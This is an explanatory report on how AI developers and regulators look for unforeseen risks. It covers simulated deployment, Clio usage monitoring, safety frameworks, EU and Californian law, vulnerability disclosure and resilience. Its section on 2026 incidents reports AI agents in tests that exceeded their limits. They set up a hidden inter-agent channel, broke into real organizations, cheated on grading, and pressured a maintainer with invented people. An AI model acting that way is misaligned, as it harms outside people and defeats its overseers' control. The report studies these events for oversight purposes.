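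Models and their tools also change. To forecast how a new model will behave, OpenAI replays old conversations and has the new model write the next answer. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the forecasts for several GPT-5 models had a median error of a factor of 1.5. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was that it would use its browser as a calculator 1.7 times in 100,000 answers. The actual figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high, mostly because the test environment differed from the real product. Across all 20 categories, the GPT-5.4 forecasts did no better on average than assuming that nothing would change, although they were usually better for behaviours whose rates changed a lot.

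OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. Old conversations may also fail to reveal what a model can do with a new tool. Adding more old conversations would not help, because the people who wrote them did not have the tool.

Even an accurate probability doesn't measure how harmful a new finding would be. In the example of 1,000 sessions, the 1.8% chance of something new could refer to a new table layout or a new way of breaking into a hospital's network, since Good–Turing counts either as one unseen kind.

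## Which dangers come to light through real use and accidents?

In October 2024, Anthropic released a version of Claude that could operate a computer. The company had red-teamed the new ability but accepted that it could not anticipate every risk, so it also monitored how people used it. It used Clio, a program that groups conversations by subject and describes each group, to analyze a large sample of conversations in which Claude operated a computer. Based on the results, the company adjusted its safeguards and acted against accounts that broke the rules.

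*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that lets analysts look for risks without knowing in advance what to look for. This is useful because users have their own goals and try things that testers never would. Developers also need the help because methods for anticipating misuse are immature and, according to Ziosi and colleagues, most organizations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

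### How Clio works

Clio processes conversations in five steps:

1. A language model reads each conversation and answers a question about it, such as what task the user wants done, leaving out private details.
2. Software converts each answer into numbers that represent its meaning and puts similar answers into the same cluster.
3. Another model reads a sample of answers from each cluster and writes a title and a short summary.
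4. The program arranges the clusters in a hierarchy, from broad subjects such as writing down to particular kinds of writing.
5. An analyst explores the clusters on a map and can colour them by other measures, such as how often Claude refused.

In research runs, Clio also discards clusters that come from too few accounts or conversations, and a model removes any summary that still contains private information. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49, or a twentieth of a cent per conversation.

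Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio's accuracy on 19,476 artificial conversations they had generated on known topics. Clio put 94% of them in the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. This is good evidence that Clio sorts ordinary subjects well, but weaker evidence about how it handles unfamiliar attacks, because the researchers chose all the categories themselves.

### What the monitoring found

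Clio succeeded most clearly at finding patterns that nobody could have seen in a single conversation. In one cluster, many accounts were asking Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but when authorized staff investigated the accounts, they found a coordinated network and removed it. They also removed a network that used one elaborate prompt for sexually explicit role-play, and several accounts that were reselling access to Claude. Because Clio compares meanings, it caught some activity that a filter for matching text would have missed.

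Anthropic used Clio again in the months before the 2024 US elections. Most of the election activity the company removed was general campaigning, such as writing campaign material, which its rules prohibit.

All of these were unexpected examples of known kinds of abuse, like the errors that crowd workers found in the hate speech program. The AI-orchestrated espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025 was far more serious, but people had worried about espionage and automated hacking for years.

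Clio can also find gaps in a developer's other defences. Anthropic uses separate programs, called classifiers, to flag harmful conversations. Tamkin and colleagues had a model rate how concerning each conversation was, then compared its ratings with the classifiers' flags for each cluster. The two mostly agreed (a correlation of 0.71), so the clusters where they disagreed were worth examining. The classifiers had wrongly flagged job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters. They often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and they flagged only 31% of the conversations in a cluster of unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes. This comparison can reveal a gap that nobody suspected, but only if the rating model recognizes the content as harmful. The model and the classifiers could both miss a dangerous request in an unfamiliar form.

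### One conversation in a million

Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio cannot prove that a behaviour is absent, and that it is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse. This is because Clio puts every conversation into a cluster, even if nothing else resembles it. Suppose one user describes a new kind of attack, and Clio groups the conversation with 1,000 others about managing computer networks. If the summarizing model reads 50 of them, it has a 5% chance of seeing the attack, and even then it might leave it out of a two-sentence summary.

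Privacy rules make rare cases harder to find because research runs discard small clusters. In safety investigations, Anthropic therefore drops the minimum cluster size and the final privacy check, and a few authorized staff can trace results to individual accounts. Finding rare dangers means accepting less privacy, and the published privacy tests do not cover these investigations.

Even the full set of protections has weaknesses. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) describes an attack on a local copy of Clio that held artificial medical conversations. The attacker knew a person's age, gender and one symptom, and could add conversations for Clio to process. The attacker recovered the medical history from up to 65% of the target conversations and was almost never wrong when confident. The automated privacy check missed major leaks.

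Anthropic acknowledges the general risk but considers such an attack impractical against its real system, because the planted conversations would have to be randomly sampled from an enormous amount of traffic. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) reports that a team from Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from published results and failed. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit did not adequately consider that outside researchers, or people they know, might plant conversations. *Urania* (2025) describes a similar system with a mathematical privacy guarantee. That system reports only keywords that several conversations share, so it too would miss a lone attacker.

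In a 2026 pilot with Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, Anthropic let three outside research groups design their own studies, each on about 250,000 conversations. The company's Safeguards team receives summaries of any misuse such studies reveal. But the results depend heavily on how researchers word their questions. If they ask Claude to name a problem in each conversation, it will name one even when nothing is wrong. Anthropic removed the answers to one of the Oxford group's questions because it suspected the wording had produced misleading clusters. The company also warns that cluster descriptions can overstate safety problems. Nobody reads the underlying conversations in these studies, so such errors are hard to catch.

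The pilot and OpenAI's audit of ChatGPT conversations both excluded business customers and software that connects directly to the model. Anthropic's safety investigations include some traffic from such software, but not from customers whose contracts forbid Anthropic from keeping their data.

### The accidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, developers and testers found that AI models had attacked real organizations although nobody had asked them to. All the known cases happened during cybersecurity tests.

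The events behind the Hugging Face break-in began earlier than OpenAI's first announcement suggested. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models' secret channel began on May 12, when an AI agent in training left a note asking other agents for a missing file. In late May, an internal team noticed an agent using the channel, as well as instances of forbidden internet access. But the leaders who dealt with the outage in July did not know the channel existed. Their repairs erased it by chance, and they restarted the tests.

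The agents had a new channel by July 8 and were inside Hugging Face's systems by July 11. They obtained some private data and the credentials for the company's messaging platform. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16, before OpenAI knew that its models were responsible. OpenAI received a security alert on July 19 and connected its models to the intrusion the next day. It then locked away the weights of the model mainly responsible, which it had never intended to release, and delayed its largest training runs.

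The agents were mostly stuck on tasks that may have had no solution. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the channel. Many agents had already obtained the right answer by cheating, but they kept attacking Hugging Face because they wrongly believed that the grading program would also check how they had found it.

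AISI's *Incident Report*, published on August 4, describes 122 runs of a test in late July. In ten of them, agents took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations. Claude Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for two. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but admitted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

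OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported on July 30 that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organizations. The test instructions said there was no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left access open. One model reached a database containing several hundred rows of a real company's data. Another published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems before the hosting site removed it. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, which its first search had missed.

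These problems went unnoticed for very different lengths of time:

| Incident | Began | How people found it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: the secret channel | May 12 | An internal team noticed it in late May, but the warning did not reach the leaders who handled the July outage | About two weeks, then nearly two months before an effective response |
| OpenAI: the Hugging Face break-in | July 11 | A security alert on July 19 | 8 days |
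| AISI | July 25 | A security alert on July 28 | 3 days |
| Anthropic: first three incidents | April, for the earliest | A search of old records in July | About three months |
| Anthropic: fourth incident | January | A second search in August | About seven months |

Understanding what had happened took even longer. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, because the models had written that they were in a simulation. By September, after further experiments, it had concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified carrying on. When researchers replayed the Mythos 5 case with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model usually continued its attack, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now says it should not have made such strong claims about what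 Claude believed based on what Claude said.

### Had the testers planned for harm from the test itself?

The testers had considered part of the danger. OpenAI had tried to isolate its models from the internet to prevent escape. It also had a program that monitored models' written reasoning during much of its training and internal coding, but it did not use the program on these tests. Anthropic had relied mainly on how the test environment was configured. It wrote afterwards that a test with only fictional targets "may appear to be low-risk", and that it needed to change how it models such threats.

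In March, AISI had announced a test of whether AI agents can escape from an isolated environment. The July case involved no escape, because the institute had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools and the test would resemble a real attack. It had judged this risk acceptable for earlier models and, by its own account, did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. Nobody had told the agents not to deceive people outside the test, because it had not been clear that models with safety training needed such an instruction.

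The testers therefore knew about the general danger but not that it could arise this way. At AISI, an AI system given a hard task and allowed to use the internet attacked a stranger.

AISI announced three changes. Staff must now justify internet access for each test instead of granting it by default. Tests will be monitored as they run, with a new ability to block actions. Test designers will assume that a capable model may exceed its instructions and will check that each task has a legitimate solution. On October 1, the institute published an update on the security changes it had made and the work remaining.

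The developers made similar changes. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company's monitoring had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by other organizations. Anthropic now asks outside testers to block internet access by default, and to tell models not to use the internet rather than that they have no access. OpenAI expects staff who receive one of its most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

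The accidents also gave testers a new behavior to test for. In late September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorized attacks of this kind in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. By September, Anthropic had also tested its models in a simulation with no legitimate solution, a kind of test it had never run before the incidents. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

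Testing a monitor on a past accident is less informative. OpenAI calculates that its current monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. But the company had already used its investigation to improve how well its monitoring recognizes these behaviours, so the result is weak evidence of how the monitor would handle an unfamiliar accident. When Anthropic tried several monitors on its own incidents, its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour. One that reviews records afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, quoted in *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026), warned that detecting incidents afterwards "will not be enough".

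### What incident records leave out

Incident databases collect reports of accidents and misuse from many organizations so that others can learn from them. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs a public monitor that gathers news reports about AI, uses AI to summarize them, and labels each event as an incident or a hazard. One entry, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), covers break-ins at three organizations between April and July but omits the incident from January.

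An event reaches a database like this only if somebody notices it, recognizes that AI was involved and tells others, and a news outlet then covers it. If each of these four steps happened half the time, the database would contain about 6% of events. The real proportion is unknown, but events often go unnoticed. The two affected organizations that Anthropic could reach had not noticed the break-ins.

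Voluntary reports are also a biased sample. A company that searches its records and publishes what it finds will appear to have more accidents than one that does neither. Attackers don't report their successes, and obvious failures are more likely to reach the news than subtle ones. Researchers can use these reports to learn what is possible, but not how common it is.

Nobody can calculate a single accident rate, even for the 2026 accidents, which organizations described in unusual detail. At AISI, agents misbehaved in ten of 122 runs, or 8%. Anthropic's first search found six harmful runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million records from a much wider variety of tests and training, and found no others of similar severity. That makes seven harmful runs in 481 million, or about one in 69 million. These rates are consistent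 with one another because most of the 481 million records came from situations that gave a model little chance to attack anyone. None of the rates can be used to infer what has happened at companies that have not searched their own records.

CSIS recommends that government agencies require incident reports and audit logs when they buy advanced AI. A legal duty to report would discourage companies from hiding accidents, but they cannot report accidents they have not noticed. Investigators can find these later by searching the logs again once they know better what to look for. Anthropic found its January incident seven months late, and could not have found it at all if the company had deleted the records.

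### When learning from use comes too late

Software companies routinely learn from failures and then repair their products, but some harms are irreversible. If someone uses an AI model to make and release a dangerous virus, withdrawing the model will not contain the virus.

Defenders of learning from use reply that developers can release a model in stages, starting with a few closely watched users. The Institute for Security and Technology argues for this in *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. Anthropic reviewed Mythos Preview for 24 hours before letting its staff use the model widely as an agent, but the most concerning behaviours appeared only afterwards, during monitored use. The institute still considers tests before release necessary, but thinks developers should rely more on staged release, live monitoring and repeated decisions about whether to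 continue.

A small first stage of a release limits both the damage and what the developer can learn. Suppose a model does something harmful in one session out of 100,000. A first stage of 10,000 sessions has about a 10% chance of revealing this, and the developer would need about 300,000 sessions for a 95% chance. If the model were then released to the public and had a million sessions a day, the harm would occur about ten times on the first day. Early users are also a poor sample of attackers, because developers choose people they trust.

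The choice may not be the developer's alone. The OECD's *Unauthorized Access and Security Concerns Over Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026) describes how unauthorized people gained access to the restricted model through a contractor. A more basic problem is that a staged release to the public would not have prevented any of the accidents of 2026, because they happened in tests before release or in testers' special versions of the models.

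Staged release still works well for many kinds of cyber misuse, where the first cases are likely to be limited and defenders can repair the flaws, but it works poorly when the first case could be a catastrophe. Monitoring may help even then, because someone planning a biological attack might ask a model for help long before doing any harm, though the developer would have to recognize the request as dangerous. Tamkin and colleagues point out that users can hide their intentions or divide a harmful project among several models, and each developer sees only its own part.

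Once anyone can download a model's weights, its developer cannot monitor its use on other people's computers, limit it to trusted users, or withdraw the copies. When downloadable models are as capable as a closed one, the first evidence of an attack will usually have to come from the victims.

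## Who must look for unknown risks, and what happens when one is found?

The companies that build the most capable AI models have promised in writing to test for a short list of dangers, but almost none has promised to look for others. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), written for the nonprofit SaferAI, scored 12 companies' safety frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median overall score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. Nine companies scored 0% on finding unknown risks, and the other three scored no more than 10%.

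A framework scores 0% if it does not mention the subject and 10% if it barely acknowledges it. To score higher, a company has to commit to looking for kinds of risk it has not yet identified and explain how it will do so. Writing that it "will" do this earns a higher score than writing that it "may". The study's main example is open-ended red teaming, but it also suggests simpler steps, such as reviewing new research. Amazon and the Emirati company G42 had written that red teaming might reveal new risks, and the chipmaker NVIDIA had written that it might test for emerging ones, but none of them described a plan.

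Meta did much better on monitoring after release, which Stelling and colleagues scored separately. It got 50% for its workshops and threat modelling exercises, and 75% for how it would add an entirely new kind of risk to its assessments. But Meta would add one only once a model could help someone carry out a whole attack scenario, which may be too late. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54% overall but at most 10% on finding unknown risks before release, because no company does better than that.

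The study measures written commitments, so a company that searches widely but promises nothing scores badly. Anthropic described open-ended red teaming in 2022, for example, but the study did not count research papers. Companies can also break their commitments, as xAI did when it released Grok 4 without a model card after promising in its framework to share test results. The near-zero scores are therefore good evidence that outsiders could not hold these companies to a search for unknown risks, but weak evidence that the companies do not search. (SaferAI also helped to write the framework of G42, which came third.)

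### What became of "unknown unknowns"

OpenAI once promised to continually look for unknown categories of catastrophic risk as they emerged. Its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (December 2023) listed four categories and called the list "almost certainly not exhaustive". The company planned to follow new research, monitor misuse and regularly consider whether to add a category.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) no longer has this process. An appendix lists 12 key changes, including a decision to give safety drills lower priority, but does not mention dropping the search for unknown categories. The company now tracks a capability most closely if its risk meets five criteria. The harm must be plausible, measurable, severe, newly possible because of AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. An unknown risk fails the first two by definition, because "plausible" means that someone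 can identify a path from the capability to the harm, and "measurable" means that someone can test for it.

The loss is smaller than it sounds, because the 2023 draft did not describe any way of searching a model for new dangers, and OpenAI still says it uses internal research and outside experts to decide what to track. It also has "research categories" for risks that do not yet meet the five criteria, such as a model deliberately doing badly on tests. But someone has to name a risk before OpenAI can track it or put it in a research category.

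*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was again revising the framework as its Astra model approached the highest level of cyber risk. By September 1, OpenAI had concluded that Astra met that level, according to its *Path to Astra*.

Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing certain kinds of advanced training. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe. Ordinary tests require a developer to respond only after somebody finds a danger, whereas a safety case requires the developer to argue that the system is safe, including that nobody has overlooked a serious danger. OpenAI calls safety cases an aspiration because new complexity emerges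 at each level of capability.

Anthropic attempts part of such an argument in its August risk report. It claims that its threat modelling is sufficient and that severe, pervasive misalignment of an unknown kind is very unlikely in the models the report covers. It supports these claims with its experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour, and its alignment tests. It lists as a limitation that capabilities might change suddenly as models grow. This is a serious attempt to reason about what testers have missed, but it concerns undiscovered examples of a threat that Anthropic has already named.

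Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires a risk report every three to six months. Each report must explain how the company identifies catastrophic risks and chooses which threat models to assess, so readers can challenge its choices. The policy does not set out a process for finding unnamed dangers. It has four capability thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned AI and one for automated research. It has no separate threshold for cyberattacks, although Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview largely because of its hacking skill. A company can evidently respond to a danger without a threshold for it, but outsiders cannot then predict what it will do. Anthropic still listed this version of the policy, in effect since July 8, as current on December 2.

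Anthropic has also changed its promise about dangers it cannot control. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports that the company originally committed to pausing development if it could not put adequate protections in place in time. Anthropic dropped that unconditional promise in February 2026, arguing that the least careful developers would set the pace if it stopped alone. It now promises to delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead over competitors and cannot make a strong case that the risk is contained.

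In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its list of risks and expanded its approach to models that might resist human control. But Stelling and colleagues found that the same revision weakened the company's monitoring commitments. It referred only to "post-market monitoring", whereas the previous version named the sources of information Google would use after release, including misuse attempts and updated threat models.

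A year later, Google added capability levels to track below its existing thresholds for misalignment and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, according to Rijo's *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (2026). These levels should give earlier warning, but only of threats already on the list. At the end of September, Google withheld its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public because of safety concerns, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses the model for weapons risks against both the old thresholds and the new levels.

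### What European and Californian law requires

European rules come closest to a legal duty to look for unknown risks. The EU's AI Act requires developers whose models pose "systemic" risks, meaning risks with large-scale effects, to assess and reduce them. Developers can show that they comply by signing and following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The Act's rules have applied to new general-purpose models since August 2, 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2, 2026.

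Measure 2.1 of the Code's Safety and Security chapter requires a developer to consider four named risks: cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The developer must also use information about similar models and past incidents to list other systemic risks that could come from its model, considering broad areas such as public health, public security and fundamental rights.

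Measure 3.2 requires open-ended testing to look for unexpected behaviour, emergent properties and the limits of a model's abilities. The purpose of this testing is to help developers understand a systemic risk they have already identified, so a developer could do open-ended testing on cyber offence and biological weapons and never examine a subject outside its list of identified risks. The duty to compile that list is broader, but a company could satisfy it with a meeting and a literature review.

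OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, is the public summary of the framework that the Code requires, and also serves as the company's framework under Californian law. Its four risk categories are the same as the Code's, and include harmful manipulation, although OpenAI had moved persuasion out of its main framework a year earlier. Regulation can therefore put a danger back on a company's list. OpenAI writes that its evaluations test the threats it has identified through threat modelling. The summary does not explain how the company would find a fifth category.

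California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train the largest models must publish a framework and follow it. The framework must cover risks from models that the developer uses only internally. Stelling and colleagues note that a developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation.

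SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The harm must also arise in one of a few listed ways, such as help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's control. The definition excludes dangers that nobody could have foreseen, so a company can comply without looking for them.

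A company that discovers a dangerous ability in an ordinary test may not have to report it as an incident. SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Most of the incidents it defines involve actual harm. One exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that raises the risk of catastrophe, unless this happens in a test designed to bring out such behavior. Otherwise, the discovery might appear in the risk summary a large developer publishes with a new model, or in the summaries of internal risks it sends to the state.

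SB 53 now requires a large developer that makes a material change to its framework to publish its reasons within 30 days. If this rule had applied in April 2025, OpenAI might have had to explain why it dropped its earlier promise to search for unknown categories of risk.

GovAI notes that company frameworks were a foundation for the Californian and European rules, which helps explain why the same categories appear in all of them. Technical standards have a similar weakness. OpenAI says that ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, informed its approach. But Ziosi and colleagues list it among the standards that mainly address narrow AI systems, which do a specific job and can be misused in far fewer ways.

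### From a software flaw to a repair

Software security has long-established procedures for dealing with a newly discovered danger:

1. The finder checks that a suspected flaw is real.
2. The finder tells the software's maintainers privately.
3. The maintainers write a repair and test it.
4. They release it, usually with a public notice.
5. Users install it.

Anthropic's Project Glasswing put unusual pressure on these procedures. The program gives selected organizations access to Mythos Preview so that they can find and fix flaws before attackers have similar models. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) reported that the security firm VulnCheck had reviewed Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by AI and counted 217 marked as fixed. Another 4,866 had been reported to maintainers, so only about 4% of the total had a recorded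 fix.

This figure probably makes the program look worse than it is. A report enters the ledger before anyone can repair the flaw, so a sudden increase in discoveries lowers the percentage fixed even if maintainers work quickly. Some repairs may also be missing from the ledger, and the total doesn't show how many of the flaws are serious. But the backlog is dangerous because attackers can search the same software. If they had a 1% chance each month of independently finding any particular flaw, they would find about 49 of the 4,866 in the first month and, with no repairs, about 550 within a year.

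Large companies can repair flaws much faster than small teams can. Krebs on Security reported in *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026) that Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October alone, more than in any earlier full year. Microsoft credited language models for the volume. Many of the programs that other software depends on have only a few maintainers, some of them volunteers, who cannot increase their output like this.

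A repair can help attackers too, because they can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed. Mythos Preview has already built working attacks on flaws that maintainers had patched. Anyone who installs updates late is therefore in more danger after a repair becomes public.

The effect on attacks is still uncertain. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities had been recorded in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI and finds that attackers still exploit about 1.4% of recorded flaws. For 100,000 flaws, that is about 1,400, more than twice as many as the same percentage would have given in 2025.

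OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls the present a "defender's window", a brief period when AI may give defenders an advantage. The company wants governments to get advanced AI to defenders and to address older problems, such as insecure software and underfunded maintenance. OpenAI sells such AI, so it has a financial interest in the first proposal. Glasswing's results suggest that maintenance needs at least as much attention as access to AI, since finding flaws is no longer the slowest step.

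These procedures work only because people already understand what a software flaw is and who should fix it. Someone who discovered a new kind of biological danger might have no maintainer to notify, and there might be no fix coming.

### An attack on new encryption

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, with results found by an internal Claude model. A lattice is a regular grid of points, usually in hundreds of dimensions. Some lattice problems are very hard to solve, such as finding the grid point nearest to a given position. Cryptographers have built new encryption on these problems because they expect quantum computers to break much of the encryption now in use.

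One paper describes a new attack, while the other three support the security of some kinds of lattice systems. The proofs have been checked by computer, as The Record reported in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026). The attack is a quantum algorithm for certain lattice problems with extra mathematical structure, which designers use to make encryption faster and more compact. It runs in quasi-polynomial time, which means that the work grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size *n*, but much more slowly than 2*ⁿ*. The formulas in this table illustrate the difference, and are not the actual cost of the attack:

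| Growth | Example | Steps when *n* = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Polynomial | *n*³ | 2³⁰, or about a billion |
| Quasi-polynomial | *n* raised to the power log₂ *n* | 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰ |
| Exponential | 2*ⁿ* | 2¹⁰²⁴, or about 10³⁰⁸ |

An attack of the middle kind is a major theoretical advance on an exponential one. It can still be impractical, though it may not stay that way. In this example, halving the exponent would reduce the work to 2⁵⁰ steps, or about 10¹⁵.

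A panel of cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (2026), reached a similar view in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography*. It found that the attack does not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA, the US standards for exchanging keys and signing data. The panel expects the attack to improve but still advises organizations to keep moving to encryption designed to resist quantum computers. On December 3, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) said it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards.

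The response took only days, probably because cryptographers had been expecting attacks on lattices for years. They knew which standards to check and could read the proofs. The new development was a model's ability to find such an attack.

A separate set of discoveries remains unpublished. The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) that Britain's cybersecurity agency had confirmed they concern cryptography now in use and are unrelated to Anthropic's lattice work. Because of these discoveries, US officials urged a faster switch to newer encryption that same week, though they saw no "immediate and widespread threat".

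Officials are telling ordinary organizations to leave older encryption because of weaknesses that outsiders cannot examine, while the newer encryption relies on lattice problems for which researchers have just published a better attack. The advice to switch is still reasonable, since the panel and NIST both examined the published attack and found that the standards hold. But outsiders cannot fully compare the risks themselves, because the weaknesses in the older encryption are not open to them.

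### The choice between disclosure and secrecy

The lattice results are a good argument for disclosure. Once the papers were public, any cryptographer could look for mistakes or improve the attack, and those responsible for the standards could say openly what had changed. Disclosure also lets other researchers search for similar problems, including in systems the finder has never heard of.

Secrecy can create suspicion that lasts for decades. The US National Security Agency supplied "seed" numbers for a widely used kind of encryption without explaining where they came from. The numbers became part of a standard in 2000, and some people suspected they hid a weakness. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* reports that in October 2026 an internal Claude model traced them to an ordinary random number generator started from a clock. This makes a deliberate weakness much less plausible.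 A short explanation at the time could have prevented years of doubt among cryptographers.

The best argument for secrecy is that nobody can take back a published method of attack. Replacing encryption across banks, governments and household devices takes years, and attackers can copy encrypted messages now and read them once they can break the encryption. Secrecy is even easier to justify for a new biological weapon, because there may be no defence to distribute.

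But a discovery made by AI may not stay secret for long. AISI estimates that downloadable models are only a few months behind the leading closed ones at hacking. If one company's model can find a weakness, other people may soon be able to find it too, including some with no reason to warn anyone. Secrecy is therefore most useful when defenders use the time to prepare.

Coordinated disclosure is a compromise in which the finder first tells the people who can repair the problem and then publishes, often after about 90 days. The deadline puts pressure on maintainers, but Glasswing's backlog makes it doubtful that they can finish in time. A strict deadline for all 4,866 flaws could give attackers thousands of useful descriptions before repairs were ready.

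Developers are trying similar compromises for their own safety findings. Anthropic allows itself to remove exploitable details from a public risk report, but it must disclose the removal. An outside reviewer must see a nearly complete version if the removed material is important and the report covers a model that has reached the threshold for automated AI research. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside organizations would examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. The arrangement includes publication rules and responsible disclosure periods.

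Outside reviewers can check whether secrecy is protecting the public or only the company, but they cannot provide the variety of ideas that thousands of specialists could if the problem were published. That variety matters most when the danger is unfamiliar and nobody knows which expertise will help.

### Named threats or general resilience

Some defences work only against a particular threat. A developer can train a model to refuse questions about a certain toxin, and a hospital can block a known piece of malicious software. General resilience means being able to withstand or recover from many kinds of harm, including ones that nobody has predicted. A hospital with offline copies of its patient records can restore them whether a criminal gang or a rogue AI agent attacked it.

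In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks, and they also want institutional reform. They consider AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but think that how fast it affects the world will depend mostly on how fast people and organizations change. If they are right about the pace, societies have some time to strengthen their defences before the worst dangers arrive.

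Resilience suits unknown risks because nobody has to identify a threat before preparing for it. A simple calculation shows when it is the better choice. Suppose a company can afford either a defence that prevents 90% of the harm from one named threat, or a general measure that prevents 10% of the harm from every threat. If the named threat accounts for a share *s* of all expected harm, the specific defence is better when

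0.9 × *s* > 0.1

which means that *s* must be above about 11%. The company can estimate the harm from the named threat, but it does not know the total, because the total includes threats that nobody has imagined. An analyst who leaves those out will make *s* too large and favour the specific defence too often.

There are also good arguments for specific defences. A tester can check whether a model still refuses to help with a known weapon, but can't test a general measure against a danger that nobody has described. Some threats, such as an engineered virus that could kill millions of people, are also so severe that preventing them matters far more than helping hospitals recover afterwards.

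General measures also protect against only some kinds of harm. Offline backups don't help against a biological virus, for example, nor does better hospital ventilation prevent a computer intrusion. A planner still has to decide which kinds of harm to prepare for, such as a failed power grid, a pandemic or a loss of secure communication. That is easier than predicting every cause, because many different attacks can lead to the same kind of harm.

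Some encryption software already takes this approach, protecting a message with an older method and a lattice method together so that an attacker has to break both. If each method had a 10% chance of failing in the next decade and the failures were independent, the chance of both failing would be 1%. The failures might not be independent, since one new mathematical idea or a software mistake could affect both methods. But the combination can protect a message from a weakness in either method, even an unpublished one.
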